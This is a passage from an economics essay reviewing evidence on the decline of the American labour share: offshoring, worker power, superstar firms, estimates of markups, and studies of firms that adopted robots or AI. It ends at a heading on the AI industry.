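Offshoring can look much like automation in the accounts. Suppose a manufacturer has value added of £100 and pays £60 in wages, including £20 to assembly workers. It dismisses them and buys the same work from a foreign supplier for £15. Value added falls to £85 and wages to £40, so the labour share drops from 60% to 47%. If the firm had instead replaced the workers with machines rented for £15, value added would have stayed at £100 and the labour share would have dropped to 40%.

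Elsby and colleagues considered offshoring the leading explanation for the decline in the American labour share. Comparing industries, they calculated that greater exposure to imports could account for 3.3 percentage points of the 3.9-point fall in payroll's share of income over 25 years. The timing also fits, since imports from China grew quickly after 2000. But industries that compete with imports also have strong reasons to automate, so this comparison may attribute some of the effect of automation to trade.

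GDN Online lists the weakening of organised labour alongside globalisation among the causes of the labour share's decline. A strong union can win its members part of a firm's pure profit. If it loses that power, pay falls and pure profit rises, even if the firm's prices, machines and market share do not change. Stansbury and Summers (2020), in *The Declining Worker Power Hypothesis*, argue that this loss of power explains the American data better than growing monopoly does. They point out that inflation stayed low while unemployment fell, which is easier to explain if workers had become less able to demand higher pay. They estimate that workers' pay above the competitive level fell from about 12% of value added in non-financial companies in the early 1980s to about 6% in the 2010s.

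If this view refers only to unions, the dates are a problem, because most of the decline in American private-sector union membership came before 2000, when the labour share had hardly moved. Stansbury and Summers also include changes such as greater pressure from shareholders and lower minimum wages, which makes the explanation more flexible but harder to test.

Researchers can find evidence for each of these causes, but Grossman and Oberfield (2022), who reviewed the literature in *The Elusive Explanation for the Declining Labor Share*, concluded that the studies together explain the decline "many times over". This often happens because a study compares industries or regions and then applies the result to the whole country. If factories in one town automate and take business from factories in another, the difference between the towns is large, but part of it cancels out in the national total.

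### Before and after generative AI

The labour share was 63.9% at the beginning of 2000, only 2.3 points below its 1960 level, according to Popular Information's *A new low for American workers*. Since 2010 it has mostly been between 54% and 57%. So at least two-thirds of the 13.4-point fall from 1960 to mid-2026 happened before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, most of it in the first decade of this century. Generative AI cannot have caused the fall before then, although older kinds of automation may have.

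The labour share falls when hourly pay grows more slowly than productivity and prices combined. Official figures for the business sector offer little evidence that automation explains the latest fall better than it explains earlier ones.

| Business sector | Hourly pay | Productivity | Prices | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | +5.4% | +3.0% | +2.0% | up slightly |
| Year to second quarter of 2026 | +3.5% | +2.1% | +4.7% | down about 3% |

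Productivity grew faster in 2024, when the labour share rose, than it has during the recent fall. If workers were losing ground because machines had suddenly become more capable, we would expect productivity growth to have sped up. The larger change since 2024 is in prices. If prices had risen by 2.4%, as in 2025, with the same pay and productivity, the labour share would have fallen by only about 1%. Roytburg notes that oil pushed up inflation in the spring and summer, and by Roberts's count energy companies contributed 18% of the increase in domestic corporate profits in the year to mid-2026. Some of the fall may therefore reverse if pay catches up.

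Gregory Daco, chief economist at the consultancy EY-Parthenon, likewise told Roytburg that the productivity gains behind record profit margins mostly predate AI. He credits a decade of ordinary automation, capital spending and restraint in hiring. AI may already be affecting profits in another way. Technology companies contributed 29% of the increase that Roberts describes, and a company that earns more by selling chips or software raises the national profit share even if its customers have not yet replaced any workers.

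National accounts show that American labour receives a smaller share of business income than it did in 2000, and that measurement explains only part of the decline. They are much less useful for identifying the cause. Weaker unions and stronger monopolies both shift income from pay to profit, and an estimated rise in pure profit may only mean that the economist assumed too low a required return on capital. National accounts also combine all companies into one total, so they cannot show whether the labour share fell because firms everywhere paid workers a smaller share of their income or because customers moved to firms that had always paid workers a smaller share.

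## Company records: superstar firms, concentration and markups

An economy's labour share can fall even if no firm changes how it divides its income. Suppose one group of firms pays 70% of its value added to workers and another pays 40%. If the first group produces 80% of the economy's value added and the second 20%, the average labour share is 64%. If customers then move to the second group until it produces 40%, the average drops to 58%, with each group's labour share unchanged. Economists call this reallocation, and they need records of individual companies to detect it.

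### Superstar firms

Autor and colleagues used the US Economic Census, a survey of business establishments that the government conducts every five years. Their data run from 1982 to 2012 and cover six sectors that account for about 80% of American employment and output. They proposed that sales had moved to "superstar firms", which are very large and productive and have low labour shares.

Several changes could have this effect, including software with a high fixed cost. In their formal model the cause is tougher competition, which lowers markups and moves sales to the most productive firms, as in Hubmer and Restrepo's explanation of retail. Lower markups raise each firm's labour share, but the shift in sales can outweigh this. In the example above, suppose tougher competition raises the two labour shares to 72% and 42% and changes the split to 50:50. The average still falls, from 64% to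 57%. The model can also give the opposite result, depending on how far ahead the most productive firms are.

The table gives changes for each sector in percentage points. The first column is the average five-year change in the share of an industry's sales made by its four largest firms. The other columns give the change over the whole period in payroll as a percentage of sales, and divide that change into three parts.

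| Sector | Sales share of top four, per five years | Payroll share of sales, total change | Average surviving firm | Reallocation among survivors | Entry and exit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing | +1.0 | −6.7 | −1.7 | −4.5 | −0.5 |
| Retail | +2.3 | −0.9 | +4.4 | −5.4 | +0.2 |
| Wholesale | +0.8 | −0.1 | +4.7 | −4.6 | −0.2 |
| Services | +0.8 | +0.2 | +1.7 | −0.8 | −0.7 |
| Utilities and transport (from 1992) | +1.1 | −1.8 | +0.4 | −3.3 | +1.1 |
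| Finance (from 1992) | +1.8 | +3.3 | +4.9 | −0.8 | −0.9 |

Sales became more concentrated in all six sectors, and reallocation between firms lowered the payroll share in each. But the overall share fell substantially only in manufacturing. In retail and wholesale, reallocation did little more than offset a rise in the share at the average firm. Payroll divided by sales is a crude measure because sales include the cost of goods bought from other firms, but the census records value added only for manufacturing. In that sector, payroll fell by 16 percentage points from 41% of value added. Reallocation among surviving firms accounts for 13 of those points, and the decline at the average surviving firm accounts for only 3.

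If superstar firms are responsible, the labour share should have fallen most in the industries where concentration rose most, and it did. In manufacturing, a 10-point rise in the four largest firms' share of sales was associated with a fall of about 1.5 points in the labour share. Autor and colleagues calculate that rising concentration could account for about half of the fall in the payroll share outside finance, though they call their estimates highly speculative. In manufacturing, where the fall was largest, rising concentration could account for only a tenth of it over the full thirty years and about a third of it after 1997, by the same calculation.

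They also tested offshoring, the explanation Elsby and colleagues favoured. They reproduced the link between imports and a falling labour share when they pooled manufacturing with other sectors, but it disappeared once they allowed for general differences between manufacturing and the other sectors. Within manufacturing, the labour share did not fall more in industries that were more exposed to Chinese imports.

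### When large firms change too

The method behind the table counts some of the change inside large firms as reallocation between firms. This is because it measures change inside firms by the simple average across firms, which gives a workshop with five employees the same weight as a carmaker. Suppose an industry has one giant with 40% of value added and 99 small firms that share the rest. The giant automates and its labour share drops from 50% to 35%, while every firm's sales stay the same. The industry's labour share falls by 6 points, but the simple average falls by only 0.15 points because the giant is one firm in a hundred. The method assigns the other 5.85 points to reallocation.

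Autor and colleagues also tried other methods that give large firms more weight. Reallocation remained important, but change within firms, mainly the largest ones, became more important. The finding that the typical firm's labour share hardly fell is therefore compatible with heavy automation by the largest firms in each industry, which Hubmer and Restrepo's model predicts.

Kehrig and Vincent (2021), in *The Micro-Level Anatomy of the Labor Share Decline*, followed individual American factories over time. They found that value added had moved towards factories with low labour shares mainly because some factories' labour shares fell as they grew. These factories charged higher prices than their peers while their labour shares were low, but the shares typically recovered after five to eight years. This looks more like temporary success with a product than a permanent monopoly. However, a company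 can replace one successful factory with another, so its advantage may last longer than that of any single factory.

### How economists infer markups

The higher prices at those factories raise the question of how much large firms charge over cost. Companies do not publish their marginal costs, so De Loecker, Eeckhout and Unger (2020), in *The Rise of Market Power and the Macroeconomic Implications*, inferred markups from what companies spend. They rearranged the equation that links the labour share to the markup and applied it to an input that firms can adjust quickly:

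**markup = output elasticity of the input × sales ÷ spending on the input**

Their input was "cost of goods sold", the line in company accounts for direct production costs such as materials and factory wages. If the elasticity is 0.85, a firm that spends £70 on these costs for every £100 of sales has a markup of 1.21, and one that spends £53 has a markup of 1.60.

De Loecker and colleagues estimated that the average markup among American companies listed on the stock market, weighted by sales, rose from 21% over marginal cost in 1980 to 61% in 2016. The median markup did not change. The average rose because markups at the top of the distribution became much higher and because sales moved towards firms with high markups.

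The formula holds for any firm that minimises its costs, whatever its customers or rivals are like. According to Fernald, Gandhi and colleagues (2026), in *Micro and Macro Perspectives on Production-Based Markups*, the weakness of this approach is that the markup is a residual. Any error in the elasticity or in the measure of spending ends up in the markup and can look like market power.

Overhead costs are the best-known example. Accounts list marketing, head-office salaries and research separately from the cost of goods sold, so that cost falls when a firm spends more on engineers and less on assembly workers. James Traina added these expenses to direct costs and found that the average markup rose only from 1.15 to 1.17 between 1950 and 2016, compared with 1.19 to 1.45 without them. But this treats all overhead as if it increased with output, whereas a company can sell more of the same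 drug without building a second research laboratory. When De Loecker and colleagues included overhead as a separate input, their estimate still rose from 0.98 to 1.32.

Even a correctly measured increase in markups need not mean higher profits. Take the automated production line from the section on models of firms, which cut the cost of a unit from £10 to £7 but added a fixed cost of £3 million a year. At a price of £11 and an output of 1 million units, the markup rises from 1.10 to 1.57, while the firm earns £1 million before and after. The general relationship is

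**pure profit as a share of sales = 1 − (average cost ÷ marginal cost) ÷ markup**

In the example, average cost stays at £10 while marginal cost falls to £7. Dividing 10/7 by the markup of 1.57 gives average cost as 0.91 of the price, so profit is 9% of sales, as it was at the start. Automation with a high fixed cost therefore raises markups, and rising markups are not an alternative explanation to automation.

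De Loecker and colleagues reply that profits did rise. Overhead grew from 15% to 21% of total costs, but markups grew by more, and the average profit rate rose from about 1% of sales in 1980 to about 8% in 2016. Calculating this rate requires an estimate of the cost of capital, which raises the same difficulties as measuring pure profit in the national accounts. The starting date matters here too. Kwon, Ma and Zimmermann found in *100 Years of Rising Corporate Concentration* (2024) that American companies' net income as a share of sales had no trend over the past century. It declined gradually from the 1940s until the 1980s and rose slightly afterwards.

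### Markups or changing technology

A firm that uses market power to raise its price should spend a smaller share of its sales on every input, while a firm that automates should mainly reduce the share it spends on labour. If the elasticities are right, the formula should therefore give the same markup whichever input a researcher uses. Devesh Raval tested this with American manufacturing data for 1970 to 2010 and found that markups calculated from labour nearly doubled, while those calculated from materials fell by half. Fernald and colleagues note that the gap is far too large to be sampling error.

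Growing market power alone cannot produce that pattern. Automation could, because it lowers the elasticity of output with respect to labour. A researcher who misses that change will mistake the falling wage bill for a rising markup. Employers' power over wages or the cost of hiring and dismissing people could also contribute.

When Mert Demirer allowed for technical progress that makes labour more productive relative to other inputs, most of the estimated increase in American markups disappeared. Foster, Haltiwanger and Tuttle found that markups rose if they assumed that all factories in a broad industry had the same elasticities, but stayed flat if they estimated elasticities separately for narrow industries using the same factories.

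A further problem is that company accounts give revenue but not prices, so a researcher estimating the elasticity cannot see how much more a firm produces when it uses more inputs. Suppose a firm with a markup of 1.25 has to cut its price by 2% to sell 10% more. Its revenue rises by only about 8%, so an elasticity estimated from revenue is about a fifth too low. That error cancels the markup, and the formula gives a value of 1 for a firm with considerable market power. This probably distorts the level of markups more than their trend, since De Loecker and colleagues found a similar rise, from 1.29 to 1.73, when they used average cost shares instead of estimated elasticities.

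### The missing companies

The most damaging criticism of the 61% estimate concerns the sample. Benkard, Miller and Yurukoglu (2026), in *The Rise of Market Power and the Macroeconomic Implications*, tried to replicate the estimate and found that the code dropped 27% of the observations, which the original article did not mention. Most of these came from companies that do not report overhead separately, although the main calculation does not use overhead. Ford, Delta Airlines and UPS have all reported it inconsistently. Such companies tend to have high direct costs relative to sales, and so low markups, and the difference from other companies has grown over time. Leaving them out therefore made the estimated average markup rise faster.

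With these companies restored, the average still reaches a similar level in 2016, but almost entirely because of banks and insurers. The database counts the interest a bank receives as sales but usually doesn't count the interest it pays as part of the cost of goods sold. The estimated markup of the mortgage company Fannie Mae rose eightfold between 2011 and 2016 for this reason. Without finance and insurance, the average rose only from just under 1.30 in the mid-1980s to about 1.35.

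De Loecker, Eeckhout and Unger replied in October 2025 that this result comes from outliers among pharmaceutical companies, many of them with very low sales. Benkard and colleagues then removed the whole pharmaceutical industry, and their estimates hardly changed. They argue that De Loecker, Eeckhout and Unger had removed only the outliers with low markups and kept those with high ones. The evidence so far favours Benkard and colleagues on this point.

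| Study | Choice that gives a larger rise | Choice that gives a smaller rise |
|---|---|---|
| Traina, listed companies, 1950–2016 | Direct costs only: 1.19 to 1.45 | Overhead included: 1.15 to 1.17 |
| Foster and colleagues, factories, 1977–2012 | Broad industries: 1.35 to 1.48 | Narrow industries: 1.25 to 1.25 |
| Demirer, manufacturing, 1961–2018 | Neutral technical progress: 1.30 to 1.50 | Labour-augmenting progress: 1.25 to 1.30 |
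| Benkard and colleagues, listed companies, 1980s–2016 | Original sample: 1.21 to 1.61 | Full sample without finance: just under 1.30 to 1.35 |

In the full sample, sales still moved towards firms with high markups, and about half of the increase at the very top remains. But the average markup within existing firms fell, whereas the original article had attributed a third of the overall rise to higher markups within those firms. This pattern is close to what the superstar model predicts when competition gets tougher. Autor and colleagues had also found that the average markup in manufacturing rose much faster than the median, although some of their methods share the problems described above.

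### National, local and century-long trends

A firm's share of national sales may be a poor measure of how much choice its customers have. Suppose ten towns each have one independent hardware shop, all the same size. A national chain opens in every town and takes half the sales in each. The largest firm's share of national sales rises from 10% to 50%, but the largest firm's share of sales within each town falls from 100% to 50%, and residents have two shops to choose from instead of one.

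Rossi-Hansberg, Sarte and Trachter found that national concentration rose in the United States between 1990 and 2014 while local concentration fell, as Akimitsu (2026) recounts in *Artificial Intelligence*. Akimitsu also reports a study which found that median concentration in narrowly defined product markets fell between 1994 and 2019. For retail, however, Smith and Ocampo (2022), in *The Evolution of U.S. Retail Concentration*, used census data on what each shop sells and found that local concentration had risen almost in parallel with national concentration.

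Local concentration is a better guide than national concentration to whether a hardware shop can overcharge. But national sales matter for the labour share even if competition has improved in every town, because a chain with a low labour share lowers the national average as it expands.

Rising concentration is also much older than the fall in the labour share. Kwon and colleagues digitised a century of American tax statistics and found that the share of corporate assets held by the largest 1% of corporations rose from 70% in the early 1930s to 97% in recent years. Concentration rose fastest before the 1970s in manufacturing and mining, and after the 1970s in services, retail and wholesale. Labour's share of national income was fairly stable over much of the earlier period, so growing dominance by large firms does not by itself lower it.

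Other countries followed a similar path. *Business Concentration around the World* (Ma, Zhang and Zimmermann, 2026) uses official statistics from advanced economies in Asia, Europe, North America and Oceania. In the countries with sales data, the top 1% of firms typically made about 50% of all sales in the 1950s and about 80% by the 2010s. This is still far from monopoly, because the top 1% in a country with a million firms is ten thousand firms.

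While sales became more concentrated, the largest 1% of employers had about half of all jobs throughout the twentieth century. Ma and colleagues suggest that large firms may have expanded by automating. Consistent with this, employment did become more concentrated in retail and wholesale, where capital per worker has grown much less than in manufacturing. But outsourcing could have a similar effect, and the top 1% by sales are not always the same firms as the top 1% by employment. Autor and colleagues report that the average real sales of the top 500 American companies by sales more than tripled between 1972 and 2015, while their average employment rose by about 60%.

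### Efficient leaders or weak competition

Autor and colleagues favour the explanation that large firms gained sales by producing better or cheaper goods. Thomas Philippon argues instead, in *The Great Reversal* (2019), that American markets became less competitive as the government enforced antitrust law less strictly. Concentration and profits would rise and the labour share would fall under either explanation, so choosing between them requires other evidence.

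| In industries that become more concentrated | If leaders are more efficient | If competition is weaker |
|---|---|---|
| Productivity | grows faster than elsewhere | grows no faster, or more slowly |
| Prices | rise no faster than elsewhere | rise faster |
| The largest firms | lose their places when better rivals appear | keep their places for longer |
| Countries with stricter competition policy | have a similar trend | have a weaker trend or none |

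The census data on productivity favour the efficiency explanation. Industries that became more concentrated had faster growth in patents, output per worker and total factor productivity, which is output relative to all inputs. But the correlation with total factor productivity growth is only about 0.06 in manufacturing when concentration is measured by the top four firms' share, so there must have been many exceptions. Autor and colleagues also cite studies that found little systematic connection between rising concentration and higher prices.

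The answer may depend on the period. Grullon and colleagues, whose work Akimitsu summarises, found that more than three-quarters of American industries became more concentrated after the late 1990s, with higher margins and no gain in efficiency. Covarrubias, Gutiérrez and Philippon (2020), in *From Good to Bad Concentration?*, concluded that concentration went with rising productivity and tougher price competition in the 1990s, but with higher prices, lower investment and weaker productivity growth after 2000. A correlation that pools the years from 1982 to 2012 would mix these two patterns.

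Philippon uses Europe as his comparison because its competition authorities became stricter while American ones became more lenient. Autor and colleagues reply that concentration rose in Europe too. In comprehensive official data, the largest tenth of firms there raised their share of sales by 2 percentage points in manufacturing and 3 in services between 2001 and 2012. Philippon and his co-authors had found a decline, but they used a commercial database that covers fewer firms, so the evidence on this point favours Autor and colleagues. Autor and colleagues also rely on a fall in the labour share across rich countries, but Gutiérrez and Piton's corrected figures show little decline in most of these countries other than the United States.

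The century-long rise is also hard to blame on recent antitrust policy. In the 2022 version of their paper, Kwon and colleagues attribute it mainly to growing economies of scale. Weaker competition could also have contributed since 2000. Baker and Scott Morton argue that American market power has grown for decades, citing several studies that all support this conclusion despite their different methods and weaknesses.

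The best evidence for the weak-competition explanation is that turnover among the largest firms fell. Of the 500 largest listed American companies in 2000, 66% had also been in the top 500 five years earlier. By 2015 the figure was 82%. Autor and colleagues also found that concentration rose more in industries where new patents were taking longer to be cited, which suggests that rivals were learning more slowly from the leaders. Firms may have reached the top by being more efficient and then become harder to displace. That would reconcile much of the evidence on both sides, and De Ridder's model predicts it when only a few firms are good at using software.

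## Studies of firms and industries that adopted robots or AI

Company records show that sales moved towards firms with low labour shares, but most don't show which firms had automated. Economists have therefore identified firms that bought robots or advertised for AI specialists and compared them with other firms. The main difficulty is that firms choose whether to automate. A manufacturer that expects its orders to double has a good reason to buy robots, but it would probably grow even without them.

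### Firms that buy robots

In *Competing with Robots*, Acemoglu, Lelarge and Restrepo (2020) followed 55,390 French manufacturing firms from 2010 to 2015. They searched a government survey, robot suppliers' client lists, customs records and tax files, and found 598 firms that had bought robots. These were about 1% of the firms but employed about 20% of the workers. According to the study's online appendix, 12 of the 21 firms with more than 5,000 workers had bought robots, compared with 37 of the 34,280 firms with ten or fewer.

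They compared the buyers with other firms in the same narrow industry and local labour market, allowing for differences in initial size and productivity. Over the five years, value added grew by about 20% more at the buyers and hours worked by 11% more, while their labour share fell by 4.3 percentage points relative to the other firms. Value added per hour rose by almost 10% more, but hourly wages by only 1% more. The differences are smaller when firms are weighted by employment. Value added then grew by 9% more and hours by 5% more, the labour share fell by 2.7 points, and the wage gain disappeared.

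*Robots and Firms* (Koch, Manuylov and Smolka, 2020) uses a yearly survey of about 1,900 Spanish manufacturers from 1990 to 2016. The survey asked about robots every four years, which makes it possible to compare the same firm before and after it adopted them. In the raw data, firms that had adopted robots by 1998 employed over 50% more people by 2016, while firms that never adopted them had cut their workforces by more than 20%. But the adopters were larger and more productive even before they adopted robots.

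To correct for this, Koch and colleagues estimated each firm's probability of adopting robots, p, from its sales, recent growth, exports and other characteristics. They then weighted each adopter by 1/p and each non-adopter by 1/(1 − p). A non-adopter with an 80% chance of adopting counts five times, because it is a good guide to how adopters would have fared without robots, while one with a 20% chance counts 1.25 times.

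With these weights, adoption raised output by almost 25% within four years and employment by at least 10%. Low-skilled workers gained jobs too. Labour costs fell by about 5 percentage points as a share of the value of production. This measure differs from the French one because the value of production includes materials, so the share would also fall if a firm started buying components it used to make. Still, Koch and colleagues found no significant fall in this share at firms that introduced computer-aided design or computer-controlled machine tools, so the fall doesn't seem to accompany every kind of modernisation.

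The weights correct only for what the survey recorded, and it did not record, for example, whether a firm had just won a large contract. Koch and colleagues therefore checked whether firms were already producing more four years before they reported robots. They estimated a head start of 7.5%, compared with an 11.5% increase at adoption in the same calculation. Because the head start was not statistically different from zero, they concluded that they had dealt with selection. But the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a substantial head start, so the 25% gain may be too high.

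A temporary boom in demand can also make a firm grow while its labour share falls, so this pattern alone doesn't prove that robots were responsible. But the booming American factories that Kehrig and Vincent studied charged high prices, while French exporters that bought robots lowered theirs. That points to lower costs at the French firms, not just stronger demand.

### What happens to their competitors

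When a firm that adopts robots takes customers from a rival that does not, comparing the two exaggerates the effect of robots on employment in the industry. If robots help the first firm to add five jobs and cause its rival to lose five, the firms' changes in employment differ by ten jobs, although total employment has not changed.

Acemoglu and colleagues measured these losses by comparing firms in the same main industry that sold different mixes of products, and so competed with robot buyers to different degrees. If robot buyers' share of a firm's markets was 10 percentage points higher, the firm's employment fell by 2.5% and its value added by about 2%, though the value-added estimate is imprecise. Its labour share did not change. The job gain at the robot buyers, weighted by employment, dropped from 5.4% to 3.5% and was no longer statistically significant.

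The robot purchases of 2010 to 2015 were associated with an overall 3.2% fall in employment in the industries concerned. Job growth at firms that bought robots added 0.7 percentage points, and job losses at their competitors subtracted 3.9 points. This calculation leaves out any jobs that cheaper manufactured goods created in other industries.

The Spanish results are similar but less certain. Koch and colleagues estimated that when robot-using firms' share of an industry's sales rises from zero to half, the other firms lose about 10% of their jobs and slightly more of their output. When they repeated the test with separate data on the number of robots installed in each industry, adopters still did better than non-adopters in industries with more robots, but the losses at non-adopters were too small and imprecise to distinguish from zero.

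### Lower labour shares at firms that were already large

Labour's share of value added in French manufacturing fell by 0.93 percentage points between 2010 and 2015, although it rose at the average firm. The method that Autor and colleagues used to study superstar firms in the United States attributes the entire fall to reallocation between firms, but it can misclassify changes within very large firms as reallocation.

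Because Acemoglu and colleagues knew which firms had bought robots, they could break this figure down. About 80% of the change classified as reallocation came from robot buyers whose labour shares fell relative to other firms'. Of this, 2.81 points arose because the buyers were already large and only 0.14 points because they grew further. The buyers had not started with unusually low labour shares, so customers moving to firms whose labour shares had always been low can explain at most the remaining 20%.

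This breakdown shows which firms account for the fall in the labour share, but not how much of it robots caused, because other things also changed at these firms. The comparison with similar firms gives a more cautious estimate. If robots lowered the labour share by 2.7 percentage points at firms that produce a fifth of value added, they lowered it by about half a point in manufacturing as a whole, which is still more than half of the actual fall.

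Südekum, Stiebale and Woessner (2020), in *Robots and the Rise of European Superstar Firms*, give more weight to reallocation. They combined company accounts from France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Finland and Sweden for 2004 to 2013 with the number of robots in each of 14 manufacturing industries. They found that robots lowered the labour share by concentrating sales in productive firms where it was already low. They separated the two causes by comparing a simple average across firms with one weighted by sales, so they too may have counted automation inside large firms as reallocation. The French study is the better guide here because they could not see which firms owned the robots, whereas it identifies the buyers.

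### Robots and markups

In the European study, if an industry's stock of robots doubled over five years, markups rose by about 3% at the 10% of firms where they were already highest and fell by 1% to 2% at the 80% where they were lowest. Productivity rose by about 1% at the most productive fifth of firms and did not change significantly at the others.

The rise in markups among the top firms disappeared when Südekum and colleagues used a more flexible production function, which lets the elasticity of output differ between firms. It was also no longer statistically significant when they predicted European robot numbers from installations in other countries. The decline among firms with lower markups mostly remained with the more flexible function, but became less certain when they used foreign installations. Robots may therefore widen the gap more by reducing markups at weaker competitors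 than by raising them at the leaders, which would fit the losses at French and Spanish rivals.

Südekum and colleagues found no similar widening in industries that invested more in computers, software or research. This is some evidence against De Ridder's theory that software entrenches leading firms. Südekum's team suggests that software was already in wide use by then and may matter more in services, which their data do not cover.

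### Robots and concentration in American industries

Firooz, Liu and Wang tested whether robot use was linked to sales concentration, using the accounts of listed companies in 12 American manufacturing industries from 2007 to 2018. In industries where the number of robots per worker grew faster, the top 1% of firms gained a larger share of sales but not a significantly larger share of jobs. A one-standard-deviation increase in robots per worker was associated with a rise of about 5 percentage points in these firms' share of sales, which averaged 31%.

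Something else might have caused both trends. For example, a successful new product could win an American company customers and lead it to buy robots. Firooz, Liu and Wang therefore predicted each American industry's robot use from the previous year's figure for the same industry in Denmark, Finland, France, Italy and Sweden. Robots spread earlier in these countries, partly because their populations were ageing faster. A new American product should have little effect on how many robots Finnish factories own, so the prediction should not reflect purely American causes. This method, called instrumental variables, raised the estimate to between 9 and 10 percentage points.

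One standard deviation in these estimates means more than ten times as many robots per worker, whereas American robot density only quadrupled between 2002 and 2016. For that increase, the estimates imply that the top firms' share of sales rose by about 3 percentage points without the instrument and 5 with it. In census data, the four largest firms' share of sales in a typical manufacturing industry rose by only about 3 percentage points between 1997 and 2012. The periods and measures differ, but the comparison suggests that the larger estimate is too high, or that something else was reducing concentration at the same time.

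There are other reasons for caution. European robot use predicts American robot use only weakly, although the link with sales concentration passes a test designed for weak instruments. A worldwide change in an industry could affect both robot use and concentration on both continents. Robots in Europe might also drive weak European firms out of business and so raise the global sales that American companies report in their accounts. The study covers only twelve industries and excludes carmaking, a heavy user of robots, because the sample had too few carmakers. Firooz, Liu and Wang say the result is not direct evidence of cause and effect.

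They used a model to estimate how much robots contributed to the rise in the largest firms' share of sales. They set it so that 8.7% of manufacturers use robots and employ 45% of manufacturing workers, as in an American survey. In the model, when the price of robots falls by 40%, as it did between 2002 and 2016, the top 1% of firms increase their share of sales from 26.2% to 27.7%. This increase is about 49% of the rise in the census data.

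The 49% figure depends heavily on the model's assumptions about customer demand and the fixed cost of adopting robots. In the main version, a firm that grows raises its markup, which holds back its sales. If markups stay constant instead, the same fall in robot prices explains 95% of the rise in concentration, which Firooz, Liu and Wang consider implausible. If adopting robots has no fixed cost, the fall in prices explains none of it. The model therefore shows that robots could plausibly have had a large effect on concentration, but it doesn't measure that effect.

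### AI hiring and concentration

The early evidence on AI was similar. Babina and co-authors found that between 2010 and 2018, concentration among listed American companies rose more in industries where the share of AI workers grew faster. Firooz, Leduc and Liu (2026), in *Will AI Intensify or Weaken Market Competition?*, reproduced this result with a different measure, the share of job adverts in which a company asks for AI skills. They then extended the analysis to 2025.

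The table shows the changes associated with a one-standard-deviation larger increase in an industry's share of AI job adverts. The concentration index is the sum of all firms' squared market shares.

| Change in the industry | 2010–2018 | 2019–2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Largest firm's share of sales | +8.1 points | +0.1 points |
| Concentration index | +30% | +1% |
| Average markup | +5% | +4% |

The link with concentration almost vanished in the second period, but the link with markups continued. The estimate for the largest firm's share of sales has a margin of error of about 3 points either way, which is small enough to rule out an effect as large as the earlier one.

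Job adverts have probably become a worse measure of AI use over time. In 2015, a company that wanted to use AI usually had to hire people to build it. By 2025, an accountancy firm could subscribe to a chatbot without advertising for specialists. Adverts are therefore better at identifying companies that build or adapt AI than those that only buy it. If many firms used AI without such adverts, the measured link between AI use and concentration could weaken even if the real link had not.

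The sample also contains only listed companies, so it cannot show whether AI helped a family firm take customers from a large chain. The period from 2019 includes the pandemic, which affected industries very differently. The results are correlations across 86 to 88 industries, and Firooz, Leduc and Liu do not claim to show cause and effect.

The markup result needs even more caution because Firooz, Leduc and Liu calculated markups from the ratio of sales to the cost of goods sold, which leaves out overhead. A company's measured markup therefore rises if it spends less on production workers and more on AI engineers, even if its prices stay the same. The continuing link could reflect greater market power or just this change in spending.

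### Why wider adoption could reduce concentration

Firooz, Leduc and Liu explain the fading link with a model similar to the earlier one for robots. In the model, the most productive firms adopt AI first, and concentration first rises and then falls.

Suppose, for example, that one large firm sells £40 million a year and six small firms sell £10 million each, so the large firm has 40% of the market, and that AI lets any firm that adopts it sell 50% more. If only the large firm adopts it, its share rises to 50%. Its share falls to 44% when three of the small firms adopt it too, and returns to 40% when the other three do.

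In the full model, existing users also expand as AI gets cheaper. Concentration, measured by the top tenth of firms' share of sales, peaks when about 15% of firms have adopted AI. It also rises and then falls when firms can improve AI with their own data, which gives large firms an extra advantage.

A recent Census Bureau survey found that about 18% of American firms use AI, so Firooz, Leduc and Liu expect further adoption to reduce concentration. Their model supports this forecast less firmly than it seems to. They tried to match the 18% figure but got only 15.2%, which puts the present American economy at the model's peak in concentration rather than safely past it.

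The location of the peak also depends partly on the measure of concentration. The top tenth of firms by sales are also the first tenth to adopt AI, so their share of sales can hardly start to fall until adoption spreads beyond them. Concentration still rises and then falls when measured by the share of the top 1%, so this pattern is more reliable than the exact turning point.

Estimates of adoption vary widely too. In a survey of senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia, about 70% of firms actively used AI. The Census Bureau's figure from about the same time was 18%. A model fitted to the higher figure might put the turning point elsewhere. The relevant measure for the model is whether firms have paid to reorganise their work around AI, which few surveys cover.

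Lower concentration would not necessarily raise the labour share. If AI spreads because the technology becomes cheaper, the average markup in the model keeps rising even after concentration starts to fall, because the costs of firms that use AI fall faster than their prices. If AI spreads because it becomes easier to set up, the average markup eventually falls as well. Firooz, Leduc and Liu think the first case fits the data better because the link between AI hiring and markups has persisted. Their inference depends on the markups being measured accurately.

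The model also compares only economies that have fully adjusted to different levels of AI, and it fixes the number of firms that use or could use AI. It therefore cannot show how long large firms would keep their lead, or whether smaller competitors would close before they could afford to adopt AI.

### Large and small users of AI in 2026

The 18% figure comes from *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026), which analysed a representative survey of American firms from November 2025 to January 2026. Firms that used AI in at least one part of their business employed 32% of workers. Use was highest among very large firms in information, professional services and finance, at 50% to 60%.

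Large firms are ahead in adopting AI, but by much less than they were with robots. The last column of the table, calculated from the other two, compares the average number of workers at firms that use the technology with the average at firms that don't. The American figures for robots are the ones Firooz, Liu and Wang used for their model.

| Technology | Share of firms | Share of workers | Average workforce of users compared with non-users |
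|---|---|---|---|
| Robots bought by French manufacturers, 2010–2015 | 1.1% | 20% | 22 times as large |
| Robots in American manufacturing, 2016–2018 | 8.7% | 45% | 9 times as large |
| Robots in all American industries, 2016–2018 | 2% | 16% | 9 times as large |
| AI in all American industries, 2025–2026 | 18% | 32% | 2 times as large |

One would expect this if small firms can rent AI cheaply instead of paying a large set-up cost. However, the survey counts a shop that uses a chatbot to write adverts the same as a bank that has automated most of its customer service. Of the firms that use AI, 57% use it in three or fewer parts of the business, most often sales and marketing. If large firms use it more intensively, their lead is greater than the adoption rates suggest.

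So far, only 2% of firms using AI say they have cut jobs because of it, while two-thirds say it helps people with their tasks. But these answers may miss gradual changes, such as not replacing people who leave. Bonney and colleagues compared firms statistically and found that employment tended to fall at those that had built AI into more business functions or invested in it for their operations. After they controlled for this, employees' use of AI for individual tasks, such as writing or searching for information, was not associated with job losses.

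Firms that used AI more broadly also performed better, but here too the reason may be that better firms adopted more of it. The survey results also do not include the effects on competitors. In France, firms that bought robots added jobs, but their competitors lost more, so employment in their industries fell.

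## The AI industry: whether the supply of automation is becoming a monopoly

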